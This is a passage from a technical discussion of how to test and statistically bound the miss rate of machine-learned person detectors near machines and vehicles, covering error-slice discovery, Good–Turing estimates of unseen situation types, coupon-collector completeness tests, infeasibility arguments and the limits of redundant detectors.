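After a test, a maker can look for what the missed people have in common. Researchers call this slice discovery, where a slice is a group of images or people. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires that the average error in the group exceed the overall average by a chosen amount, and that the members be as similar to each other as possible. Without the second requirement, the group of all missed people would qualify, and the maker would not learn what they have in common.

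Some methods need no attribute list. DOMINO, for example, uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to turn each picture into a series of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers. It then groups the pictures using these numbers and the tested network's errors, and uses a language model to describe each group. In principle, it could find a factor that no engineer had thought of.

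Gannamaneni and colleagues tried DOMINO and two similar methods, Spotlight and SVM-FD, on the celebrity portraits in which a classifier often failed on women wearing hats. The portraits came with 40 human-checked attributes, so they knew which combinations had the highest error rates. DOMINO's top group had 11,726 pictures and contained 64 per cent of all the errors, but its description was too general to show what the pictures shared. The group's overlap with each of the five combinations with the highest error rates, measured as the share of pictures in either group that were in both, was between 13 and 24 per cent. The overlap was about 32 per cent for Spotlight, which gives no description, and at most 16 per cent for SVM-FD, though SVM-FD's description correctly mentioned hats.

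Despite the low overlap, these methods may have found real weaknesses outside the 40 attributes, as Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge. But if nobody can tell what a group has in common, an engineer can't add the shared feature to the list or collect more images that have it.

The team's own method starts from a list and searches for weak combinations on it. For pedestrians, it works as follows:

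1. A program cuts every person out of the test images, discards those that are too small to judge, and records whether the network missed each one.
2. CLIP labels each person for every listed attribute that the data set does not already record, such as age or clothing colour.
3. A search program, SliceLine, goes through all single values and all pairs of values. It ranks the groups by error rate and size, and normally keeps only those with at least 1.5 times the average error rate.
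4. The program corrects the error rates for wrong labels, using a sample of labels that people have checked, and SliceLine searches again.
5. The program merges the two rankings and removes duplicates and groups for which the correction is unreliable.

The correction in step 4 is

e = (a × q − b × (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1),

where a is the error rate among people who have the label, b is the rate among those who do not, p is the share of labels that are right, and q is the share of people without the label who really lack the attribute. Suppose the network misses 30 per cent of the people whom CLIP labels as wearing hoods and 6 per cent of the others. If p is 0.80 and q is 0.95, the corrected miss rate for people in hoods is 36 per cent. If the labels are no better than guesses, p + q is 1 and the formula gives no answer.

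The team tested how often the method recovers known weaknesses by generating tables of 200,000 simulated samples with nine yes-or-no attributes and planting higher error rates for certain values. About 30 of the 162 possible groups counted as weak. When more than 80 per cent of the labels were right, the method found nearly all the weak groups. When only 10 to 40 per cent were right, a search without the correction found a few, while the full method still found most, along with some false alarms. On the celebrity portraits, the method's top seven groups included the six that were actually weakest.

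These recovery rates are good, but every planted weakness involved an attribute on the list. The method cannot find any other kind of weakness, and Gannamaneni and colleagues name incomplete lists as a limitation. The method also found combinations that mattered in real street images. On the BDD100k driving images, a detector missed about 6 per cent of all people but an estimated 22 per cent of one group, which made up 14 per cent of the people. That group would account for more than half of the misses. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour came up repeatedly in the descriptions of weak groups.

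Unreliable labels are a serious obstacle to testing the factors that matter near machines. The team estimates that CLIP recognised only 30 per cent of the people in bright clothing in BDD100k and 23 per cent in Cityscapes, another street data set. On images taken from trains, it recognised 66 per cent of the people in bright clothing and 55 per cent of the construction workers. The main weakness on the rail images concerned age, but only about 42 per cent of the people CLIP labelled "young" there were young.

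### Asking a language model for the list

A maker can also ask a language model which conditions to test. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, had GPT-5.5 suggest dangerous conditions for pedestrian detection and kept six that a program could recognise: darkness, people close to vehicles, small or distant people, motion blur, glare and crowds. None of the six concerned clothing. The program scored 1,000 street images by adding the weights of the conditions present in each, and Hüger examined the 200 highest-scoring images. In 98.5 per cent of them, the detector had missed someone and at least one listed condition was present. The same was true of 34 per cent of 200 random images.

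The comparison is weaker evidence about finding failures than these figures suggest, because it excludes misses outside the six conditions. Of the 1,000 images, 634 matched none of the conditions, so a random sample could hardly have scored above 37 per cent even if the detector had missed someone in every image. The detector, a very small network, missed a larger share of people in the random images (95.5 per cent) than in the selected ones (87.3 per cent).

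The selection method helps explain this, because the program used the detector's own output to decide whether an image contained small people, crowds or people close to vehicles. If the detector found nobody in an image, the image could not receive any of these labels. Hüger warns that such labels can share the detector's failures and that the results do not measure the detector's reliability. A maker would therefore do better to label test images with something other than the detector under test.

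### Longer lists or a long tail?

A supporter of coverage can point out that almost every factor above could now be put on a list, and that several were already on one. Adding a factor late can also take little effort, as the Bosch team found with road friction. And a planned test of combinations exposed the problem with reflective clothing, which a random sample of night-time encounters could easily have hidden.

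Critics can reply that the cars were already on sale, and that one had done well in an earlier planned test. The researchers knew to add each factor only because a detector had failed on it or someone already suspected that one might. A factor that makes one detector fail also may not affect the next one the same way. The Accord collided in all five of its tests with reflective clothing, while the Malibu did better with it. The maker of a third system would know to test reflective clothing but not what the result would be.

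Koopman argues that the number of unusual situations is effectively infinite, partly because ordinary things combine in new ways. One of his examples is a student at a street corner wearing a T-shirt printed with a large stop sign. Even if a list includes "clothing" and "traffic signs", a tester would have to think of putting a sign on clothing. He adds that retraining on a known problem may not fix it, and cites a US school district that tried without success to help Waymo teach its robotaxis to stop for school buses.

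The evidence supports using coverage to find weaknesses, and after these studies a maker would have little excuse for ignoring clothing, body size or weak outlines. It gives much less support to the claim that a list is complete. To judge completeness, it would help to know whether new factors account for a shrinking share of misses as the list grows. Koopman says the aim was always to catch enough cases that the remaining risk is acceptable, not to catch every case. Estimating that risk requires a record of how often new factors turn up over a known number of encounters. The tests above identified factors, but they used staged crossings and collected images, so they don't provide that record.

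## Can the risk from unlisted factors be estimated?

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) asked how much a billion miles of test driving would improve an automated car that runs into an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. The car would have about 1,000 surprises during the test, but the benefit depends on how many types of surprise there are. If there are 100 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the engineers see each type about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, they see only about 1 per cent of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

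A long tail, or heavy tail, is a large number of individually rare conditions that together make up a notable share of encounters or failures. Koopman argues that such a tail limits what testing can achieve. Suppose half of a car's surprises come from 50 more common types and half from 50,000 rarer ones. After a billion miles and a round of fixes, the car has a surprise every 2 million miles, and another billion miles would hardly reduce that rate.

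The arithmetic assumes that a fix removes one type of surprise completely and has no effect on the others. The second part may be too pessimistic. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a blog post from the same year, Koopman expects that generalising from what engineers have seen to whole classes of unusual situations will help. The first part may be too optimistic, since retraining on a known problem sometimes fails, as it did with the robotaxis and the school buses.

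Koopman doesn't claim to know the shape of the tail. The slide that introduces it has a question mark in its title, and in 2026 Koopman still wrote only that the tail "might be" too heavy for developers to catch enough rare events. However, the number of types of surprise that appear only once in the test record is evidence about the shape. If there were 100 types, hardly any would appear exactly once in a billion miles, whereas if there were 100,000, the engineers would see about 995 types, about 990 of them exactly once.

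### Counting the types seen once

The Good–Turing estimate uses this pattern to calculate the chance that the next encounter will be of a type nobody has seen yet. Suppose a maker records n encounters at a site and sorts them into types, such as "person carrying a sheet of plasterboard". If N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once, then

unseen exposure ≈ N₁ / n.

With 12 such types in 10,000 encounters, the estimate is 0.12 per cent.

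This works because each recorded encounter can be treated like a new one and compared with the other 9,999. Its type is new if none of the others share it, which is true of 12 of the 10,000 encounters, the ones whose type appeared only once.

A type with probability p is absent from n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected unseen exposure is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all types. The expected number of types seen exactly once is the sum of np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives the estimate's average value, which equals the expected unseen exposure after n − 1 encounters. The estimate is therefore too high on average, by at most 1/n.

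For Koopman's 100,000 types, the formula gives 990 divided by a billion miles, so the predicted rate is one new type of surprise every 1.01 million miles. Koopman gives the same figure for the car after the fixes.

McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, trace the method to Alan Turing's work on the German navy's Enigma codes. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to reuse some entries, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely the current entry was to have been used before. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, published the analysis in 1953.

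### How far off the estimate can be

McAllester and Schapire also proved an upper bound. With confidence 1 − δ, the unseen exposure is at most

N₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n).

For 12 types in 10,000 encounters and 95 per cent confidence, this gives 9.3 per cent, almost 80 times the estimate. The bound is so loose because it holds however common or rare the types are. Its second term shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing that term to 0.12 per cent would take about 59 million encounters.

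The typical error is much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) estimates it as √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If six types appeared twice, the typical error is about 0.05 percentage points, so the unseen exposure probably lies between 0.02 and 0.22 per cent. With 10,000 encounters and the least favourable type frequencies, the typical error would be about 0.8 percentage points.

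The estimate is least informative when it is zero, which happens when no type appeared exactly once. A type that accounts for one encounter in 10,000 could still be missing, because a recording of 10,000 encounters has a 37 per cent chance of not including it. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no other formula can fully solve this problem. In one of their examples, adapted here to 10,000 encounters, nearly all encounters at two sites are of one type. The exceptions make up one encounter in 100 million at one site and one in 10 billion at the other. A recording from either site would almost certainly contain only the common type, so any formula would give the same estimate for both, although their unseen exposures differ by a factor of 100.

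A maker therefore has to assume something about how the frequencies of types fall off to estimate a very small unseen exposure. The Good–Turing estimate becomes accurate in relative terms if the tail is heavy enough, for example if the frequencies follow a power law. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) derives much tighter confidence intervals under assumptions of this kind. So the method works best in the situation that worries Koopman, where types seen only once keep turning up.

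### The same count in software testing

Software testers use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop testing. A fuzzer tests a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who collects species, where a species might be all inputs that take the same path through the code. If n inputs have exposed no error, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, because an input that exposes an error would belong to a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends using the same bound to assess the risk that remains after fuzzing.

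This bound doesn't hold for person detectors, because they can miss someone of a type they usually recognise. For a detector, the estimate covers only the types that nobody has seen, so misses within known types have to be added to it.

An encounter can also contain several new things at once, such as an unfamiliar coat and an unfamiliar tool. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses the same problem in software, where one input can reach several new pieces of code. Counting the pieces of code seen only once gives an estimate of the expected number of new pieces per input. That expected number is an upper limit on the chance that an input reaches at least one new piece. A maker who counts coats and tools separately gets a similar upper limit on the chance that an encounter includes a new coat or tool.

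### Assuming that a type is missing

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, approach the question from the other side. They assume that a type is missing from a recording and work out how long it could have stayed hidden. Their model is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of football stickers someone has to buy to get every player. The method has four steps:

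1. Sort the recorded traffic into types, such as "lane change" or "emergency braking", and calculate the frequency of each.
2. Add an imaginary type with a chosen probability, p_new, and scale the other frequencies down so that they all add up to one.
3. Simulate drawing types at random until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that is enough in 95 per cent of the simulations.

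If the real recording is longer than this and contains no new type, they consider the list complete for all types at least as common as p_new.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to drone footage of traffic on German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes with up to nine vehicles into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table shows how many scenes each study requires at 95 per cent. The last row shows the number of draws needed to see just the imaginary type, which is −ln(0.05)/p_new.

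| Types | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues, motorway, 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Same study, motorway, 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Same study, city, 6 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| Same study, city, 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Same study, 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
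| Same study, 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
| Imaginary type alone | 2,996 | 29,957 | 299,573 |

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the simulation spends nearly all its time waiting for it, and the answer is about 3/p_new. This is the formula for a clean test run again. (The two figures near 333,000 are about 11 per cent higher than they should be, since every known type in those rows is far more common than the imaginary one.)

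The larger numbers come from known types that are rare. Some of the 30 city types occur once in 10,000 scenes, so the simulation needs many draws before they appear too. Roßberg and colleagues had 9,841 scenes to sort. If one of their 128 categories contained a single scene, seeing that category again with 95 per cent confidence would take about 29,500 draws, close to their figure of 29,986. They conclude that the number of categories matters, whereas Hauer and colleagues found that it doesn't. The two results are compatible if the frequency of the rarest category is what matters, because finer categories tend to be rarer.

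A recording can therefore pass this test at 95 per cent only if every known type appears in it at least three times. A type that appeared once would be missing from a second recording of the same length 37 per cent of the time, and one that appeared twice, 14 per cent. So the maker with 12 types seen once would fail the test for any p_new, and any recording that passes has a Good–Turing estimate of zero. There are enough motorway scenes only for 64 categories and a p_new of 0.001.

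A maker can get a stronger result by finalising the list first and then recording new encounters. If 30,000 new encounters all fit the list, the maker can use the clean-run formula to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most one encounter in 10,000 falls outside it. This limit holds however many types of unlisted encounter there are.

### An overlooked class of obstacles

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* adapts the coupon collector's method to driverless freight trains and uses an imaginary type for obstacles the detector misses. The researchers divide the images that a network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images are in the same class if the first can gradually become the second without changing the network's output along the way. A tester then draws obstacle images at random from a large database until every class has appeared, and repeats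 this many times. If a substantial number of images fit no class, the engineers retrain the network and start again.

If the images do fit, the researchers suppose there is an overlooked class with probability p_u. They calculate how many draws are needed to include it with high confidence, and the tester makes those draws as well. If no image from an overlooked class turns up, they conclude that the classes are complete.

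They prefer this to counting misses directly, because a direct count takes a very large sample when misses are rare. But it is doubtful that their method needs fewer images. The detector misses every image from the overlooked class, and the probability that n random images include none from that class is (1 − p_u)ⁿ, however the tester groups them. Both methods therefore need about 3/p_u images to find the class with 95 per cent confidence.

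For the hazard rates, the researchers assume miss rates instead of taking them from such a test. Each module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. They assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles and that the two err independently, so the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. With an obstacle or degraded sensor data twice a day, the rate of dangerous misses for one module is

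(2/24) × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from its inputs but would be roughly right for one obstacle a day. Both figures are far above the paper's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. When three modules work together, the train brakes unless all three agree, so an obstacle goes unreported only if all three miss it. That gives

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

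as the paper states, which is about 300 times below the limit.

The large improvement depends on all six channels missing obstacles independently. An overlooked factor that made all six miss the same one obstacle in 1,000 would raise the rate to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the limit. The researchers propose a statistical test of whether a module's two channels rely on the same pixels.

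### When new types go uncounted

All these methods work only if someone notices when an encounter is of a new type. The network that sorted the motorway scenes assigns each one to the closest category, so even a scene unlike any other never counts as new. One of the city distributions in the study by Hauer and colleagues has the same problem, because it uses six types that researchers had defined by hand, and they point out that this prevents the discovery of others. Near machines, a tester who records reflective strips on black overalls as "dark clothing" would overlook the feature that kept two cars from braking.

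The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides the types. If the list includes the value "other" for carried objects, the sheet of plasterboard is recorded as "other" and never counts as new. If the tester records the exact shade of every jacket, each encounter becomes its own type and the estimate is 100 per cent.

Some researchers replace types with a measure of similarity. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) treats a case as new if it is further than a set distance from every earlier one. The tester can again estimate the chance that the next case is new by leaving out one case at a time. If the distance depends on many measurements, the sample may have to be exponentially large before most later cases have a close neighbour in it. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studied the chance that the next case resembles one seen exactly a given number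 of times, such as once, and proved that the worst-case error in estimating it is of the same order as for identical types. The proof requires a similarity rule fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a tester who decides after the recording which jackets look alike. It also doesn't cover cases that resemble nothing seen before.

Repeated encounters with the same person can also distort the estimate. If a worker who carries plasterboard all day passes the robot arm 20 times, that type no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate falls even though the maker has learned no more about other rare types. The maker can avoid this by counting shifts instead of encounters. At ten encounters an hour, 10,000 encounters fill 125 eight-hour shifts. If 12 types each appeared in only one shift, the maker should expect about 12/125, or roughly 0.1, new types in the next shift. About one new type every ten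 shifts sounds much less reassuring than 0.12 per cent of encounters.

Testers can also bias the count by choosing what to record next based on what they have already found. Many fuzzers do this, because they build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* finds that the usual estimators then substantially underestimate the risk, so an engineer who trusts them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. Similarly, a maker who films wherever unusual clothing seems likely will find more types to add to the list, but can't use the standard formula on the result.

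Even a perfectly random sample can include only what is in its source. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. In the rail method, the tester draws from a database, so an obstacle that nobody photographed can never turn up. Likewise, the maker couldn't learn anything about winter coats in an unheated warehouse from recordings made in a heated factory in summer.

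Conditions also change after the recording ends, such as when a factory buys new uniforms or changes its lamps. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, says that assuming unchanged conditions is normally wrong, but that the calculation is still useful as a best case. A claim is too optimistic if the evidence would be too weak to support it even under unchanged conditions. For example, a maker who closes the list and then sees 10,000 encounters without a new type can claim at best that unseen types make up less than 0.03 per cent of encounters.

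### From unseen exposure to a miss rate

An unseen exposure of 0.12 per cent contributes between zero and 0.12 percentage points to the overall miss rate. In the sum over cells, the unseen types add one term, which is their exposure multiplied by the miss rate among them. The Good–Turing estimate gives only the exposure, and the miss rate could be low because most people of unseen types may be easy to detect.

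The upper end of this range is 12,000 times the limit for the packing arm, which is allowed to miss at most one person in ten million. To meet that limit, the detector would have to miss fewer than one in 12,000 people of unseen types, even if it never missed anyone of a known type. If only one miss in a hundred leads to harm, missing fewer than one in 120 would be enough. Nobody can test whether the detector meets either figure, because nobody has seen these types yet.

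The types seen once give the maker some indication of how much unseen types add to the miss rate. Suppose the detector missed the person in 3 of those 12 encounters. If the maker leaves out one encounter at a time, as before, the one left out is a new type that the detector misses in 3 of 10,000 cases. Unseen types therefore add an estimated 0.03 percentage points to the miss rate. This estimate requires a record of who was there from some source other than the detector, and results from before any retraining on those encounters. If the detector missed none of the 12, the estimate would be zero, but the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence would still be about 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the rate allowed for the packing arm.

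More recording lowers these figures, at a rate that depends on the tail of the frequency distribution. Suppose the frequencies follow a power law in which a type ten times further down the ranking is a hundred times rarer. The unseen exposure then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of encounters. Reducing it from 0.12 per cent to one in ten million would take about 1.4 trillion encounters, whereas a direct test could bound the miss rate at that level with thirty million encounters and no misses. With a heavy tail, showing that almost nothing remains unseen takes far more encounters than showing directly that the detector rarely misses anyone.

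The estimate is more useful for questions that don't require such small numbers, such as whether a list made at one factory suits another. If 20 of the first 1,000 encounters at the second factory are of types not on the list, unlisted types make up about 2 per cent of encounters there. The maker then knows that the 0.12 per cent from the first factory doesn't apply, and can use the recordings of those 20 encounters to decide what to add to the list.

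## How much testing does a direct failure-rate claim need?

Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 involves a factor that nobody has thought of and that always makes the detector miss the person. If the maker records 3,000 encounters at random from real use, the chance that at least one involves this factor is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. The maker then sees a miss and can check the recording to see what happened. A staged suite of 30,000 tests could leave the factor out entirely, because the suite contains only what its planners put into it.

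The best reason to prefer counting misses to planning tests is that unlisted factors turn up in a random sample as often as they do in use. The tester doesn't need to name them, or to assume that misses come from at most two attributes, or at most six. At ten encounters an hour, 3,000 encounters take 300 hours, less than two weeks of continuous operation. But a sample of that size with no misses only rules out miss rates above one in 1,000, and the packing arm's limit is ten thousand times lower.

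### Three million hours

At ten encounters an hour, the thirty million clean encounters the packing arm needs would take three million hours, or 342 years for a single arm running nonstop. A maker with 1,000 arms in use, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need a year and a half. One miss raises the requirement to about 47 million encounters. Even a detector with a miss rate one-tenth of the limit has a 26 per cent chance of at least one miss in the first thirty million.

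A busier arm would not shorten the test. It supplies encounters faster, but it also has to meet a stricter miss rate, and the two effects cancel:

hours without a miss = 3h / T,

where T is the hourly target and h the probability that a miss leads to harm. With T at 10⁻⁶ and every miss harmful, the answer is three million hours however many people walk past.

The maker can collect these hours while an older safeguard still protects people. If the arm already stops whenever anything enters a fixed zone, the new detector can run alongside that safeguard without controlling the arm. Someone may have been present at each stop, so a reviewer can check the stops at which the detector reported nobody. People may behave differently once the arm no longer stops for everything, so these encounters may differ somewhat from those after the change.

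### The infeasibility results

The same arithmetic applies in aircraft engineering, where the targets are much stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time between failures is 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester would wait, on average, over a million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

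They also asked whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a rule that is easy to remember. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours without one is

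t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. Debugging also has diminishing returns, because common faults show up early and rare ones remain. After 40 failures in a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 71 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Koopman's long tail of surprises is also made up of many problems that are each rare.

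The best-known figures for cars come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The safer the cars are, the longer this takes, because there are fewer deaths to count.

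Person detectors near machines have less demanding failure-rate targets. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" only for rates below 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and the packing arm's target of 10⁻⁶ per hour falls in the range they call moderate. The three million hours of testing it needs is still long, but over 3,000 times shorter than 10¹⁰ hours.

Some of these researchers did not think that testing has a fixed limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object that others credit them with a numerical limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant to show how much failure-free operation each claim requires, so that readers could judge whether that much was feasible. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability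 in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

Butler and Finelli described an exception for systems that seldom receive an input but that a tester can run quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a day in use, even their extreme target takes only 1.3 years. For a person detector, collecting the data would still take the three million hours, because someone has to record the encounters and establish from another source that a person was there. Replaying thirty million recorded encounters at a tenth of a second each would then take one computer 35 days.

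### What large fleets can measure

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. That project became Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Seven of its crashes injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers over the same distance. If such crashes are independent, the true rate of crashes that injure pedestrians is below one per 21 million miles, with 95 per cent confidence.

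IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) supports the general result with a separate analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, which found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge from each report whether a human driver would have told the police about the crash. They couldn't calculate rates for other companies, which don't publish their mileage. They consider the current reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

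Waymo's fleet still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so Waymo does not report them as a separate category. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. When Waymo gave 50,000 rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that driving 300 million miles without a death would take about 20 years. The fleet then grew so much that it had driven nearly that far by June 2026. Koopman also assumed that no software update ever introduces a defect, an assumption he called wildly favourable.

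These figures measure harm directly, so Waymo doesn't have to estimate how often a miss leads to a crash. But they don't give a miss rate, because a car may miss a pedestrian who steps back in time, or hit one it detected but could not avoid. A robot maker could count injuries across thousands of installed arms in the same way, but only after workers have been exposed to the risk.

### Starting from a belief

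A maker who has built similar detectors may have reason to expect a low miss rate. Bayesian statistics can combine this expectation, called the prior, with the test results. But a maker can get almost any answer by choosing a convenient prior. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this by requiring a single statement, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the miss rate is at most one in a billion". As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains, the method then uses the prior that gives the lowest confidence among those that fit the statement.

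After a clean run, the least favourable prior puts the believed 90 per cent exactly at one in a billion and the other 10 per cent just above the limit. The confidence after n clean encounters is then

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the strength of the belief, g the very low rate it refers to and p the limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses this approach to reduce RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million. The formula gives the same number for someone who is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the death rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. For the packing arm, with g at one in a billion, the results for 95 per cent confidence are:

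| Prior belief in a miss rate of at most one in a billion | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| No prior, ordinary bound | 30 million |
| 50% | 29.7 million |
| 80% | 15.7 million |
| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 94% | 1.9 million |
| 95% | 0 |

A maker who is 50 per cent sure can skip almost none of the testing, and one who is already 95 per cent sure needs no test. The belief also has to be that the failure rate is well below the limit. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the detector just meets the limit would still be 90 per cent sure after any number of encounters without a miss, because in the worst case a detector that just meets the limit and one that just exceeds it fail at nearly the same rate.

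So the maker has to justify a strong belief in a very low miss rate, and it is hard to see how. Engineers can argue that some simple safety software probably contains no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for self-driving cars because they rely on imperfect learned models, and the same applies to a learned person detector. Past success doesn't help much either. If n earlier products all met their targets and the maker started with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five detectors that met their targets, the chance is 6/7, or 86 per cent. But the maker would have needed three billion encounters without a miss for each of the five to know that it misses at most one person in a billion.

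The method also requires more testing than others when the system fails during the test. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods compared. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* justifies the extra miles by arguing that the other methods can be optimistic without anyone noticing.

### Two detectors instead of one

Adding a second detector seems to reduce the required testing much more. If the two detectors miss people independently, each can miss one person in about 3,160, and both will miss the same person only once in ten million encounters. A tester can check each detector with about 9,500 encounters without a miss, which takes 950 hours at the packing bench instead of three million hours.

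Almost all of the reduction in testing depends on independence, as it did for the six channels on the freight trains. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote once a second, each wrong once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, the system's probability of failing in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent. They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

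One reason could be that different programmers make similar mistakes. Another, which Littlewood and Strigini point to, is that some inputs are harder than others. This applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose that 0.2 per cent of workers are hard to see, that each of two detectors misses half of these, and that neither misses anyone else. Each detector then misses one person in 1,000, so independence would predict that both miss one in a million. But they both miss a quarter of the hard cases, which is one person in 2,000, or 500 times as many.

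Combining different kinds of sensor should help, because grey overalls in front of a grey wall affect a laser scanner much less than a camera. But a pallet hides a worker from both. To measure how often both fail together, a tester might check whether the scanner detected the people the camera missed. If the camera misses 1,000 people in a million encounters and the scanner detects all 1,000, the scanner's miss rate on those people is below 0.3 per cent, and the joint miss rate is below 0.001 × 0.003, or three in a million. A million encounters in which the pair never missed anyone would give the same bound directly, so splitting the calculation in two does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

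A second channel is still worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, consider it well established that diverse versions give some increase in reliability over a single one. But the maker can't multiply the two miss rates and claim the product without evidence about joint misses.

### Asking less of the detector

The maker can also change the machine so that a miss does less harm. If only one miss in a hundred hurts anyone, as in the earlier example of a slow arm, the test shrinks from three million hours to 30,000. Twenty arms running continuously would complete that in about nine weeks. The maker still has to justify the one-in-a-hundred figure, but it depends partly on speeds, forces and stopping distances, which engineers can measure without waiting for rare events.

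*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* derives a failure-rate limit for part of a system that detects "No Entry" signs on taxiways and warns the crew when an aircraft approaches one. The pilots are still supposed to see the sign themselves, so the study rates the loss of a warning as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. It divides this limit among the parts of the system, which leaves the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. It then halves that figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation to account for the average number of signs and the length of a flight.

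The next step translates this limit into a requirement for single images. At up to 30 knots, with the sign in view from 85 metres, the system gets 12 images in which to recognise it in time, and it confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. Confirmation therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability q, the probability of that is

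Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. It reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. The study sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten would be good enough.

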